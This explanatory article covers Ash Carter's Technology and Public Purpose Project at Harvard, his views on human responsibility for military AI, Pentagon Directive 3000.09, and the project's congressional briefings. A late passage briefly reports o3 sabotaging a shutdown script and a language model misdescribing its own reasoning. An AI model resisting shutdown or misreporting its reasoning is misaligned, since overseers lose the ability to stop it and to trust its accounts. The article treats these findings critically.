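# Ash Carter's Technology and Public Purpose Project at Harvard's Belfer Center

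## Why Ash Carter founded the project and what it set out to do

The Technology and Public Purpose Project (TAPP) was a research and training program at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, part of the Harvard Kennedy School. It aimed to steer artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other new technologies toward the good of society as a whole. Ash Carter, a physicist and former US secretary of defense, founded the project. He directed the Belfer Center from 2017 until his death in October 2022. The project began in 2018. According to the Belfer Center's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), it has not been active since the summer of 2023.

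### A physicist at the Pentagon

Carter studied physics and medieval history at Yale and earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Oxford in 1979. He then moved from particle physics into defense, working briefly for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. In the 1980s he evaluated President Reagan's "Star Wars" plan for space-based missile defense and concluded that it would not work. He joined the Harvard faculty in 1984. From 1993 to 1996, as an assistant secretary of defense, he oversaw the Nunn-Lugar program, which removed and eliminated nuclear weapons in the former Soviet republics.

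From 2009 to 2011 Carter ran weapons buying for the whole Defense Department. The post covered large, slow programs such as the F-35 fighter, but he later recalled that the war in Afghanistan preoccupied him daily. Troops there needed mine-resistant vehicles, surveillance balloons, dogs and ballistic underwear within weeks, and he had to buy them through a system that planned ten years ahead. He was then deputy secretary from 2011 to 2013 and secretary from February 2015 to January 2017. Harvard announced his return in March 2017. In the Belfer Center's *Ash Carter to Lead New Technology and Global Affairs Effort*, he said he wanted to explore "how innovation can advance the public good".

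### The idea of public purpose

Carter explained his thinking most fully in an August 2018 lecture to the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign-policy forum. The Belfer Center published the lecture as *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good*. It honored the historian Ernest May, who had held that officials reason mostly from history, so Carter argued from history too.

Carter began with the physicists who had taught him. Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and others belonged to the generation that built the atomic bomb, or came just after it. They were proud of a weapon that, in Carter's telling, had ended one world war and deterred another, but they knew it also threatened humanity's existence. They understood the technology best and treated its dangers as a problem for them to solve, so they worked on arms control, nonproliferation, missile defense and reactor safety. Carter (2017), in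 *What I Learned from the People who Built the Atom Bomb*, had named two of the resulting technologies: reconnaissance satellites, which let countries check that others are keeping a treaty, and containment vessels, which hold in radioactivity when a reactor leaks.

Carter saw a different culture in Silicon Valley. The digital industry, he said, grew out of the hippie and counterculture movements and inherited their distrust of government. Its founders expected the public good to emerge through "a popular and supposedly freer mechanism". In a shorter version of the lecture, the Belfer Center's *America Needs to Align Technology with a Public Purpose*, he called this ethos libertarian. He was more hopeful about the students he was meeting at Harvard and MIT, many of whom wanted to do something more important than sell advertising, though not as a career in government.

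Carter based these broad portraits mainly on personal acquaintance. The physicists he admired also disagreed about what the public good required. A sense of duty brought both Teller and Carter into policy, but Teller became a leading champion of the same space-based missile defense that Carter had judged unworkable.

"Public purpose" was Carter's name for the goal he wanted technologists and officials to share. He preferred it to "public policy", which suggests government action alone. In his youth, most of the important technology had come from America, and much of that from government. By 2018 technology was commercial and global, so he thought some moral guidance would have to come from companies and entrepreneurs. The two terms were easy to confuse, and a Belfer Center press release in October 2020 called the program the "Technology and Public Policy" project.

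Carter also thought that technological progress was "unstoppable" but did not follow a fixed path. He argued that the laws of nature set only a general direction. Which technologies develop fastest depends heavily on the mission that motivates and rewards innovators, whether that is curing disease, selling advertising or defending a country. A society that changes the mission or the reward can therefore change what its engineers produce. Calling progress unstoppable rules out halting a dangerous technology before anyone has discussed that option. Carter offered the claim as his judgment, without arguing for it, and his favorite example fits it poorly because arms control agreements cap or ban particular weapons.

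He was also vague about what counts as good. When an interviewer asked him in the Harvard Gazette's *Bending technology toward the light* (2020), he said he hoped for the benefits of technology without the hate, and for higher productivity without people feeling obsolete. In his foreword to the Belfer Center's annual report (2019), Carter gave the project's working list of values: privacy, safety and security, transparency and accountability, and inclusion. The list helps people notice what a technology puts at risk, but it doesn't help them decide what to do when two of the values conflict.

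### The farm-to-factory argument

Carter used the Industrial Revolution to argue that technology does not sort itself out. Hundreds of millions of people moved from farm to factory, and he acknowledged that their lives were mostly much better in the end. But with mass production, buyers who had once trusted a local craftsman they knew could not know who had made a tin of meat or a bottle of medicine in a distant factory. Food and drug rules made it reasonable to buy from strangers. Child labor laws, compulsory schooling, boards of public health, labor unions, investigative journalism and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 dealt with other harms. Carter called these "non-technical innovations" and held that they, and not technology or economics alone, had made the transition a success in America.

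The analogy supports a modest conclusion. Industrial America prospered under many new laws, so its success is not evidence that markets and inventions alone are enough. It is harder to say whether the reforms caused that success. Carter remarked that the transition had failed miserably in Russia, but he did not ask which reforms Russia had lacked, or how much war and autocracy contributed to the failure. Some of his history was also imprecise. In the lecture, he gave part of the credit for regulating foods and medicines to the Chartists, a British movement that campaigned chiefly for the vote. He did not mention them in the shorter version he published that November.

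Carter himself pointed out another weakness in the precedent. The adjustment to industrialization took decades and brought urban slums and the rise of communism along the way. He doubted that the present pace of change would leave as much time. If he was right, the precedent offers less comfort, because even over those decades the reform laws came too late for many factory workers.

Carter did not discuss who brought about the reforms on his list. Unions, journalists and legislators pushed through much of it from outside, often against the factory owners, whereas the atomic scientists were insiders acting on conscience. A university project that recruited technologists and sought their company was always going to lean toward the scientists' approach.

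His view of regulation shifted, however. In the 2017 essay he warned technologists that if they failed to act, the problems would be "solved" (his quotation marks) by lawyers, legislators and regulators. By August 2018 he wanted a mix of self-regulation by companies and informed regulation by government. He thought the congressional hearings with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held between those dates, had wasted a historic chance to work out such a mix.

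In the lecture, Carter argued that antitrust law could reach Facebook even though its service is free, because Senator Sherman and the early judges cared about the general public good as well as prices. He was wary of breaking the company up, since the pieces might compete for the lowest common denominator. He preferred to let users switch between channels that selected content differently. One would maximize advertising revenue, and the others would follow the user's own choices, popularity, or the judgment of professional journalists. A public commission would write some rules for all of them. Carter presented this as a thought experiment and left open who would run the less profitable channels.

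### Bridges from the Pentagon to the technology industry

As secretary of defense, Carter had already built three organizations to bring technologists into public work. The Defense Innovation Unit opened offices in Silicon Valley, Boston and Austin, where young companies could learn what the military needed and how it spent its research money, and Pentagon officials could learn how startups worked. The Defense Digital Service brought engineers into the Pentagon for a "tour of duty" of a few months or a year to work on problems such as planning air strikes that would spare civilians and protecting military networks from hackers. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, chaired the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group whose members included Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn.

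Carter told the Harvard Gazette that this bridge-building was a commitment he "wanted to bring over to Harvard". The project's fellowships, which gave practitioners a limited period of public-minded work, resembled the tours of duty, and its regular meetings of professors, executives and officials did some of what the board had done. Chris Lynch, the founding director of the Defense Digital Service, was on the program of an early event that the Belfer Center held with Carter, and the Belfer Center (2021) later listed him among the project's non-resident fellows. Without the Pentagon's budget and authority, the project could not offer a startup a contract or give an engineer a live military problem, as a defense secretary could, so it had to rely on persuasion.

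Of the Pentagon originals, the office that helps the military buy technology has lasted better than the ones through which technologists served and advised it. That office, the Defense Innovation Unit (2026), announced in January 2026 that it had become a field activity of the department, and by July its director was setting out his plans in DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’* (2026). Almost all the staff of the Defense Digital Service resigned in 2025 under pressure from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*. The War Department (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered the merger of the Defense Innovation Board with an older science board. The innovation board had proposed the ethics principles for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The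 Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy omits them, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

### Beliefs, work and fields

The project's stated beliefs, as the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose* records them, condense the lecture:

- Technology's advance is inevitable, but progress for everyone is not guaranteed, so people have an obligation to foresee the dilemmas and find solutions.
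- No single remedy will do. Solutions need both government regulation and self-governance by the technology sector.
- The next generation of technology and policy leaders has to act, and needs support and inspiration to do it.

Its work also took three forms. The staff produced practical resources, such as factsheets for lawmakers and an award for responsible technology, trained people, chiefly through fellowships, and convened experts who would not otherwise have met. Every month, the Boston Tech Hub Faculty Working Group, which Carter hosted with Harvard's engineering dean, Frank Doyle, brought professors from Harvard, MIT and other universities together with people from industry and government. Carter and Doyle (2019) wrote in *Boston Tech Hub Faculty Working Group Annual Report 2018-2019* that each fall session examined one emerging technology, and that the group turned to possible policies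 in the spring. It met seven times that first year. By 2021 its subjects ranged from social media algorithms to mRNA therapeutics.

The project covered digital technology, biotechnology, and jobs and training. In the digital field, Carter worried most about social media and AI. He wanted a human being to be responsible for what an AI system does, as he said the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already required. In biotechnology, he feared a repeat of the early internet. Techniques that had once required a doctorate and an institution's budget were becoming available to amateurs. Anyone could send in a DNA sample and receive the full sequence by email the next day, and shared laboratories in Cambridge let beginners use equipment worth millions of dollars. He predicted that fast venture capital would follow and bring in people who had never worked under the rules on human subjects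 and personal data that come with federal research funding.

Carter had the least to offer on jobs. He liked to ask engineers working on the driverless car to save some of their energy for the "carless driver", meaning the people who drive trucks and taxis for a living. But he proposed little to help these drivers beyond the lifelong, more widespread, online technical training he had suggested in 2017.

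### Staff, money and ties to industry

Carter was the project's faculty director. Laura Manley was its director until August 2021, and Amritha Jayanti was its associate director. In 2021 they had a project manager and two research assistants, so the project depended heavily on fellows and students. Eric Rosenbach, who had been Carter's chief of staff at the Pentagon, was faculty director in the project's last months.

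It is unclear who funded the project. In 2017 Robert and Renée Belfer, the center's longtime benefactors, endowed Carter's professorship and gave further money for student aid, research initiatives and policy work. Some of that money may have reached the project. The Belfer Center named three funders of Russia Matters, another of its projects, in its annual report for 2023, but it named none for Carter's project there or on the project's own page.

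Corporate money did pay for a sister effort, the Council on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence, which the center set up in April 2018 with Bank of America as founding donor for three years. The Belfer Center's *Harvard Kennedy School and Bank of America Announce The Council* includes Carter's endorsement and the partners' statement that Harvard's faculty and staff would set the research agenda. American Banker's *BofA's Bessant on responsible AI, cyberattacks and data encryption*, however, describes the council as an initiative of the bank's own technology chief, Cathy Bessant. The council belonged to a different Belfer program, so its funding doesn't show who paid for Carter's project.

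Carter's own ties to industry drew criticism. In May 2022 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, attacked America's Frontier Fund, a new investment fund for defense-related technology, in *Working the Refs*. Its main target was Schmidt, who it feared could steer public money toward companies he had invested in. It identified Carter as a member of the fund's board and as the secretary who had picked Schmidt to lead the Defense Innovation Board, where Schmidt's suggestions about vendors had reportedly worried at least one government ethics official. The group did not mention the TAPP Project, but one of Schmidt's investments was Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military. Its co-founder and chief executive, Chris Lynch, gave the closing remarks at the project's last summit, according to Jayanti's *Summit Envisions a Future of Public Purpose-Driven Innovation* (Belfer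 Center, 2023). These ties are evidence of a close-knit network but fall well short of showing that any company influenced the project's work.

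## Keeping people responsible for what AI does, in weapons and elsewhere

To judge military AI, Carter (2022), in *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, imagined a secretary of defense facing reporters the morning after an American airstrike killed bystanders and telling them, "It's tragic, but it's not our fault: the machine did it." Carter thought people would rightly find that answer immoral. In his 2018 lecture, he had predicted the same trouble for the designer of a driverless car that killed an old man, saying that judges would insist on "an accounting of human responsibility".

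To secure that accounting, he signed a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and, in the 2022 essay, proposed a routine for building and checking AI systems of any kind. He wrote the essay for the journal *Dædalus* while he was leading the project.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

As deputy secretary of defense, Carter signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. Its central rule is that designers must leave a weapon's commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, controls that a trained operator can readily understand, and a clear way to switch functions on and off. A weapon that cannot finish an attack in the time its commander intended must stop or request more human input.

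Some weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. In 2012 the officials were the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. Autonomous weapons, which select their own targets once someone has activated them, usually need approval. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against a sudden or massed attack, as long as they do not target people.

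The distinction can be subtle. Under the glossary of the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but one who sends a weapon to look for any tank of a certain model has not, so that weapon counts as autonomous.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, a power Carter held when the directive took effect. The 2012 text did not let him waive the legal review. The directive does not cover cyberweapons or mines.

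### Three accounts of the same rule

In the 2018 lecture, which the Belfer Center published, Carter said that the directive required a human to make the decision in every system that could use lethal force or assist in its use, and that there would be "no literal autonomy". The directive contains no such rule, and its review procedure allows officials to approve autonomous weapons as well as reject them.

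Four years later, Carter still wrote that the Pentagon would not use "truly autonomous systems" to kill. But he now called the phrase "man in the loop" technically ignorant and "utterly infeasible", because such machines are useful when they act faster than people or out of contact with them. He compared them to a guided anti-air missile, which steers itself to its target with software that engineers wrote and tested years before. On this account, people exercise much of their judgment before the attack, when they design and test the weapon.

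The 2022 account is closer to the text. The 2018 account could be read as a description of practice, since a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. But Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review.

Carter's description matched a common misreading of the directive. A former official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside suspected the department of stockpiling killer robots. Lawfare also described a widespread belief, inside and outside the department, that the directive banned certain weapons. Still, it is striking that Carter, who signed the directive, described it as stricter than it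 was, especially since he did so to reassure the public.

### The 2023 update and the policy in late 2026

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, three months after Carter's death. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible office, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the update was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The update created a working group to support the senior reviewers and added the Pentagon's 2020 ethics principles for AI. Weapons must now use technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Officials must also review a weapon again if a change to its algorithm, mission or surroundings takes it well outside what they approved.

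Other changes gave the military more freedom. The 2012 tests were supposed to "ensure" that a weapon worked as anticipated, whereas the 2023 tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. The list of exemptions also grew to include supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, including the phrase about human judgment. Outsiders also cannot see how officials apply it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since included a section on notification of waivers in the defense law for fiscal 2026, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

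The policy came under much more pressure in 2026. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon retaliated. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reported that a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional. The directive's vocabulary doesn't help settle such disputes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*,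 argued that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

President Trump then signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz pointed out that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

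The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted firmer rules. Its draft defense bill, finished in June, would write the senior review into law. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. However, Liang noted that the Pentagon office that would check the testing faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut, and that the bill's passage through Congress was uncertain.

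The Pentagon is organizing to use far more of these weapons. Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Owen West, who is leading the work, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which Carter created.

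### Carter's procedure for checking AI

In the *Dædalus* essay, Carter asked what could justify the risk of a terrible error. He answered that in one sense nothing could, but since people were going to use AI anyway, engineers and officials should look for ways to limit the errors. He divided an AI system into its algorithm, its data and its application.

Carter wanted buyers of algorithms to make ethical behavior a design requirement from the start. Engineers had often told him that a feature was impossible, but he had found that they usually managed it once the customer refused to buy without it. He expected companies to underinvest in the necessary research "until some terrible wrong occurs", so he asked the government to pay for it.

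Carter also wanted safeguards on the design process, modeled on those for nuclear weapons. These weapons have coded locks, and the military requires two people with the same specialist qualification to be present whenever anyone moves, repairs or touches one. Even as secretary of defense, Carter could not be alone with a nuclear weapon. In the 1990s he had seen this combination of locks and procedures keep weapons safe as the Soviet state collapsed. For AI, he proposed that two or more equally qualified people check each other's work.

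Carter used the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Boeing had changed how the older 737 handled in flight, and two of the new planes crashed. He blamed the software's designers for abandoning an established rule that flight controls must take readings from two separate sensors, and the Federal Aviation Administration for failing to check the changes thoroughly. The case supports his call for redundancy, but it also shows that certification can fail even in an industry with long experience of it, and AI had no comparable tradition of inspection when he wrote.

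Carter still recommended outside certification, partly because companies do not want to show their algorithms to one another, whereas government agencies routinely handle the secrets of competing firms. He suggested that inspectors use a second AI system to run huge numbers of inputs through the one being inspected and look for odd outputs. They could find defects this way without understanding every internal calculation.

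An audit of the data would begin with where it came from and how it was collected. Carter did not think a user's "informed consent" should excuse companies, because few people can foresee what they are consenting to. The auditors would then look for gaps, such as having few examples from a minority group, and for outdated or biased material. They would check the labels, since people labeled most datasets at some point, deciding, for example, which pictures showed dogs and which showed cats. Finally, they would compare the training data with the data the system would receive in use.

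How much of this work is needed depends on the application. Showing someone the wrong advertisement does little harm, so Carter was content to leave customers to deal with such errors. He wanted much closer scrutiny in war, policing, medicine, driverless vehicles, and decisions about credit, housing and jobs.

### An illustration: the false-alarm problem

In a hypothetical example, software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950 vehicles. That gives about 48 correct flags and 100 false ones. About two-thirds of the flags are wrong, even though the software has classified 99% of the vehicles correctly.

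The false flags outnumber the correct ones because targets are so rare. A developer who tested the same software on a set where half the vehicles were targets would see almost no problem.

| Situation (10,000 vehicles) | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set with 5,000 targets | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| Battlefield with 50 targets | 48 | 100 | 32% |
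| Same battlefield, two independent systems must agree | 45 | 1 | 98% |

Carter's comparison of training data with data from actual use is the check most likely to catch this. An AI tester would also catch it, but only if given a realistic mix of vehicles. A design requirement would help if the buyer specified the right number. This system would meet a requirement of 99% accuracy, but if the buyer required nine flags in ten to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. Auditing the labels matters too, because if the people who tagged the pictures mistook farm trucks for launchers, even the 95% and the 1% would be wrong.

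The last row of the table applies the logic of the two sensors, so it depends on the two systems making unrelated mistakes. If both were trained on the same pictures, they may well mistake the same bus for a missile launcher, so the second system would add little.

These checks can reveal the error rate, but someone must still decide how many wrongly flagged vehicles to risk attacking in order to stop 48 real threats, and whether to accept more missed targets in exchange for fewer false alarms. An operator also needs enough time to look at each flag properly. Under the directive, software that only suggests targets for an operator to choose from is semi-autonomous, so this system could avoid the senior review even though most of its suggestions are wrong. The ordinary testing rules would still apply.

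### Does careful checking settle who is responsible?

Philosophers had raised a deeper objection long before Carter's essay. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so it is unfair to blame them for it, but the machine cannot bear the blame either. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to weapons. He held that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that the programmer, the commander and the machine all fail this test when a weapon is truly autonomous, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

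Carter did not discuss these philosophers, but he conceded much of what they had said. He wrote that it is usually impossible to retrace how an AI system reaches an inference, that many engineers contribute to the system over many years, and that it is unreasonable to blame the final seller or user unless they were negligent. His answer was to hold people responsible for the care they take. He considered it indefensible to deploy AI for an immoral purpose or without the checks, but if people have applied the checks with care, he wrote, "occasional tragic outcomes are defensible".

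This deals well with carelessness and with errors of a known kind. A commander who knows that two in three of the targets flagged are wrong and attacks them all has knowingly taken a risk, and courts and armies have long held people responsible for that. The objection still applies when a weapon fails in a way that no reasonable test would have predicted. Carter's secretary of defense would then have to tell the reporters that everyone had followed the procedure, and a bereaved family might hear little difference between that and "the machine did it". The secretary could at least name the officials who approved the weapon and explain what risk they had accepted. That would be an improvement, but the Pentagon would have to disclose reviews on which it currently refuses to comment.

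Carter had earlier hoped for something better than procedure. In 2018, he told designers who said they could not trace an algorithm's reasoning to change the design: "you had better make it transparently accountable." By 2022, he considered literal transparency "completely impractical". He never explained the change. The change weakened his position, because a checker who cannot see why a system works has to infer from tests that it will keep working. In 2023, by contrast, the Pentagon required technology that its personnel can explain.

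Later research suggests that Carter overstated the case both times. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the internal steps by which a language model reached its answers, though their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model also gave a false account of its own arithmetic, describing the schoolbook method of carrying the one when its internal calculations had followed a different route. Designers can therefore recover part of a system's reasoning, but they cannot rely on the system's own account of it.

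Carter also claimed in 2022 that AI had not yet raised a new ethical quandary. The false-alarm example supports him, because doctors who screen for rare diseases face the same arithmetic and a similar choice between missed cases and false alarms. Experiments on human control are harder to reconcile with his claim. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs, despite being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Bombs and airliners do not work around their own off switches, and the nuclear two-person rule was designed to guard against people and accidents, not a weapon that resists shutdown.

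One can still argue for Carter that the relevant moral principle, that nobody should deploy a dangerous thing they cannot control, is old. On that view, the experiments reveal a new engineering problem but not a new ethical one. However, he would have counted a puzzle as new only if neither expert scrutiny nor any existing moral principle could resolve it. Few puzzles could meet that standard, because principles as broad as his apply to almost any case. The experiments weaken his practical advice more than his ethical claim. If AI systems can misreport their reasoning or resist instructions, inspectors have to check the "checking AI" as well.

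### Carter's appeal to Google's engineers

Carter's argument depended on technologists being willing to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video. They argued that Google should not be in the business of war. Managers had assured them that the software would not launch weapons, but the employees answered that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help launch weapons. They feared for Google's reputation and its ability to recruit, and wrote that the company could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to someone else. In June, Google said that it would not renew the contract.

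In his lecture that August, Carter imagined telling Google's staff at a town hall that his directive governed the Pentagon's conduct. This was weak reassurance, because he had just said the directive required a human decision in every lethal system, which it does not. He would also ask whether they were comfortable working for the Chinese military, because he believed it had access to any work they did in China. That question might embarrass Google, but it doesn't address the concerns of an engineer who objects to working for either military.

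His better argument was that nobody was more qualified to steer the Pentagon than the people who understood the technology. He asked them to follow the atomic scientists and help find solutions instead of "sitting on the sidelines". The employees could have replied that refusing is also a way to steer. Joseph Rotblat, one of the atomic scientists, left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience and spent decades campaigning for disarmament.

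The dispute with Anthropic was a harder test of Carter's advice. The company had chosen to work with the Pentagon and tried to set limits while doing so, and the Pentagon punished it for keeping them. Technologists who take part can still improve a weapon's design and testing, as Carter hoped, but they have less reason to expect the Pentagon to let them decide how it uses the weapon.

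## Advising lawmakers and recognizing responsible technology

Carter's hope for informed regulation depended on lawmakers who understood what they were regulating. Early in his career he had worked for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to advise it on technology. The OTA produced about 700 reports before Congress cut off its funds in 1995. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020) records a December 2019 hearing at which the chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson, said that Congress had lacked a single trusted source of technical advice ever since. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican, recalled that many in his party had wanted the office gone because they thought it duplicated other advice and had strayed from its duty to be unbiased.

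Carter saw the consequences of this lack of expertise in the 2018 Facebook hearings, where one senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how the company could stay in business when its users paid nothing. The project responded with research on how Congress gets technical advice, short briefings on particular technologies and, later, proposals for regulating digital platforms. It also ran an award, the Tech Spotlight, to encourage responsible technology without waiting for legislation.

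### Why Congress struggled with technology

In September 2019 the project published its findings in the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*. The researchers had consulted more than 140 people, including former members of Congress, staff, scientists and lobbyists. They found that Congress was one of the most advised bodies in the world, but that much of the advice was biased, too dense or unclear about policy. They also found that Congress had let its committees and support agencies shrink, which left too few people who could absorb technical material.

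The researchers made four recommendations:

- Congress should create a support body for science and technology, with leaders from both parties and both chambers. It would offer options instead of a single answer.
- Members and committees should hire more scientists and engineers, through paid internships for students and better routes for people in mid-career.
- Congress should spend more on itself, so that it could keep experienced staff.
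- Outside experts should send short, timely material written for its readers.

The researchers expected critics to say that this would waste money, that Congress is for generalists, and that it can already call on plenty of outside experts. They replied that few people think Congress handles technology well. That may be true, but it doesn't show that more expertise would solve the problem. They considered political gridlock a shallow explanation, yet one of their examples was the lack of a federal privacy law. The parties had been arguing over whether such a law should override state laws and whether it should let people sue, and a technical adviser could not have settled either question.

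Laura Manley, the project's director, testified at the December 2019 hearing. The committee wanted to know whether to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) or expand the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress and had already begun building a technology team. Carter argued in The Hill for acting soon and pointed out that a House committee on modernizing Congress had unanimously backed an improved OTA. Miesen and Manley's *Building a 21st Century Congress* (2021) gives a playbook for technology assessment. In *The Congressional Futures Office*, Tudor and Warner thanked Carter and Manley for help with their design for a new office.

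Four years after the hearing, *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) still argued for more expertise. It cited a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

### The factsheets

The project could at least improve the briefings that Congress received. In the summer of 2019, it and Harvard's engineering school published factsheets on genome editing, solar geoengineering, the internet of things and machine learning. Later subjects included AI and post-quantum cryptography. Experts from several institutions wrote the factsheets. Manley told the Harvard Kennedy School that they were written to avoid policy prescriptions. They explained a technology to lay readers and summarized the options.

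The AI factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence* (Santus, Christin and Jayaram, 2020), began with a technical account that sorted AI systems by how broad their abilities are, how engineers build them, how they learn and what they do. A classifier, for example, decides whether a picture shows a horse or a dog, while a generative model makes new pictures of them. Systems can learn from examples labeled by people (supervised learning), by looking for similarities on their own (unsupervised learning), or by getting rewards for succeeding at a task (reinforcement learning).

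A list of current rules followed a survey of companies and research groups. It ranged from product liability law to European data protection, and included the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The list gave "robust human-in-the-loop systems" as an example of what the directive stressed. This is a common misreading, since the directive doesn't require a human in the loop.

The factsheet then covered eight public concerns, including opaque decisions, bias, privacy, lost jobs, fake images and the concentration of data in a few companies. It closed with questions for policymakers to ask about a particular AI system, such as:

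- Can a human agent override the system, and what information would tell them when to do so?
- Where did the training data come from?
- Could someone repurpose the system for discrimination?
- What performance threshold made the product ready for sale?

The questions were probably the most useful part for a busy staff member, who needed no technical training to put them to a company. They also covered much of what Carter later wanted inspectors to check. But the factsheet did not explain how to recognize a good answer. If a company answered the last question with "99% accuracy", a staff member would need to know about the false-alarm problem to see how little that might mean.

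In April 2023 the project merged its AI and machine learning factsheets into a longer primer, *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning* (Eddine Abail, Nadadur and colleagues 2023). The primer added sections on generative AI, copyright, carbon emissions and the working conditions of people who label data, and greatly expanded the list of national strategies and laws. It had no closing list of questions, although the Belfer Center describes such questions as part of every brief. It raised a few in the text, such as who owns what a generative model produces. It also departed from Manley's rule against prescriptions by urging the United States to develop a comprehensive AI strategy.

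The primer contained some mistakes that mattered in a document for non-experts. It gave OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as an example of adversarial learning, in which one model makes fakes and another learns to detect them, but DALL-E does not work that way. It described the European Union's Digital Services Act as awaiting final approval, although it had been in force since November 2022. It also left out the Pentagon's weapons directive, which the department had reissued three months earlier.

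Much more of the primer is now out of date. In 2023 it described AI applications as narrow, each designed for a single task, with no prospect of general AI in the near future. By 2026 a single model could write software, interpret images and prove theorems. The primer also described reinforcement learning as disappointing outside constrained settings such as board games, but developers now use it to train models to reason and write code. The European AI Act, then a draft, became law in 2024. The primer's list of public concerns has dated much less than its technical account, and most of the list is still useful in 2026.

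### Disclosure and standards for digital platforms

The project's largest policy study was the Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative. According to the Shorenstein Center, Harvard's center on media and politics, it and the Belfer Center launched the initiative in August 2021. Carter led it with Nancy Gibbs, the Shorenstein Center's director and a former editor-in-chief of TIME. The initiative's staff consulted more than 100 experts and stakeholders and collected more than 200 existing proposals for governing online platforms.

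*Towards Digital Platforms and Public Purpose* (2023), the final report of the Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative, counted more than 58 proposals that Congress had considered and blamed the lack of progress on a shortage of "confidence and political will" in a partisan debate. This was much closer to the gridlock explanation that the project had played down in 2019.

To get around the deadlock, the authors wanted the debate to start from harm to people. They listed seven kinds of risk: to health and safety, money, privacy, reputation, work, sovereignty and public goods such as local news. They left misinformation off the list because they treated it as a cause of harm rather than a harm in itself. A false post claiming that mugwort induces abortions, for example, could injure someone who believed it. They hoped that politicians who could not agree about free speech might agree to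 protect children's health. Perhaps they would, but the disagreement is likely to return once someone proposes removing a harmful post.

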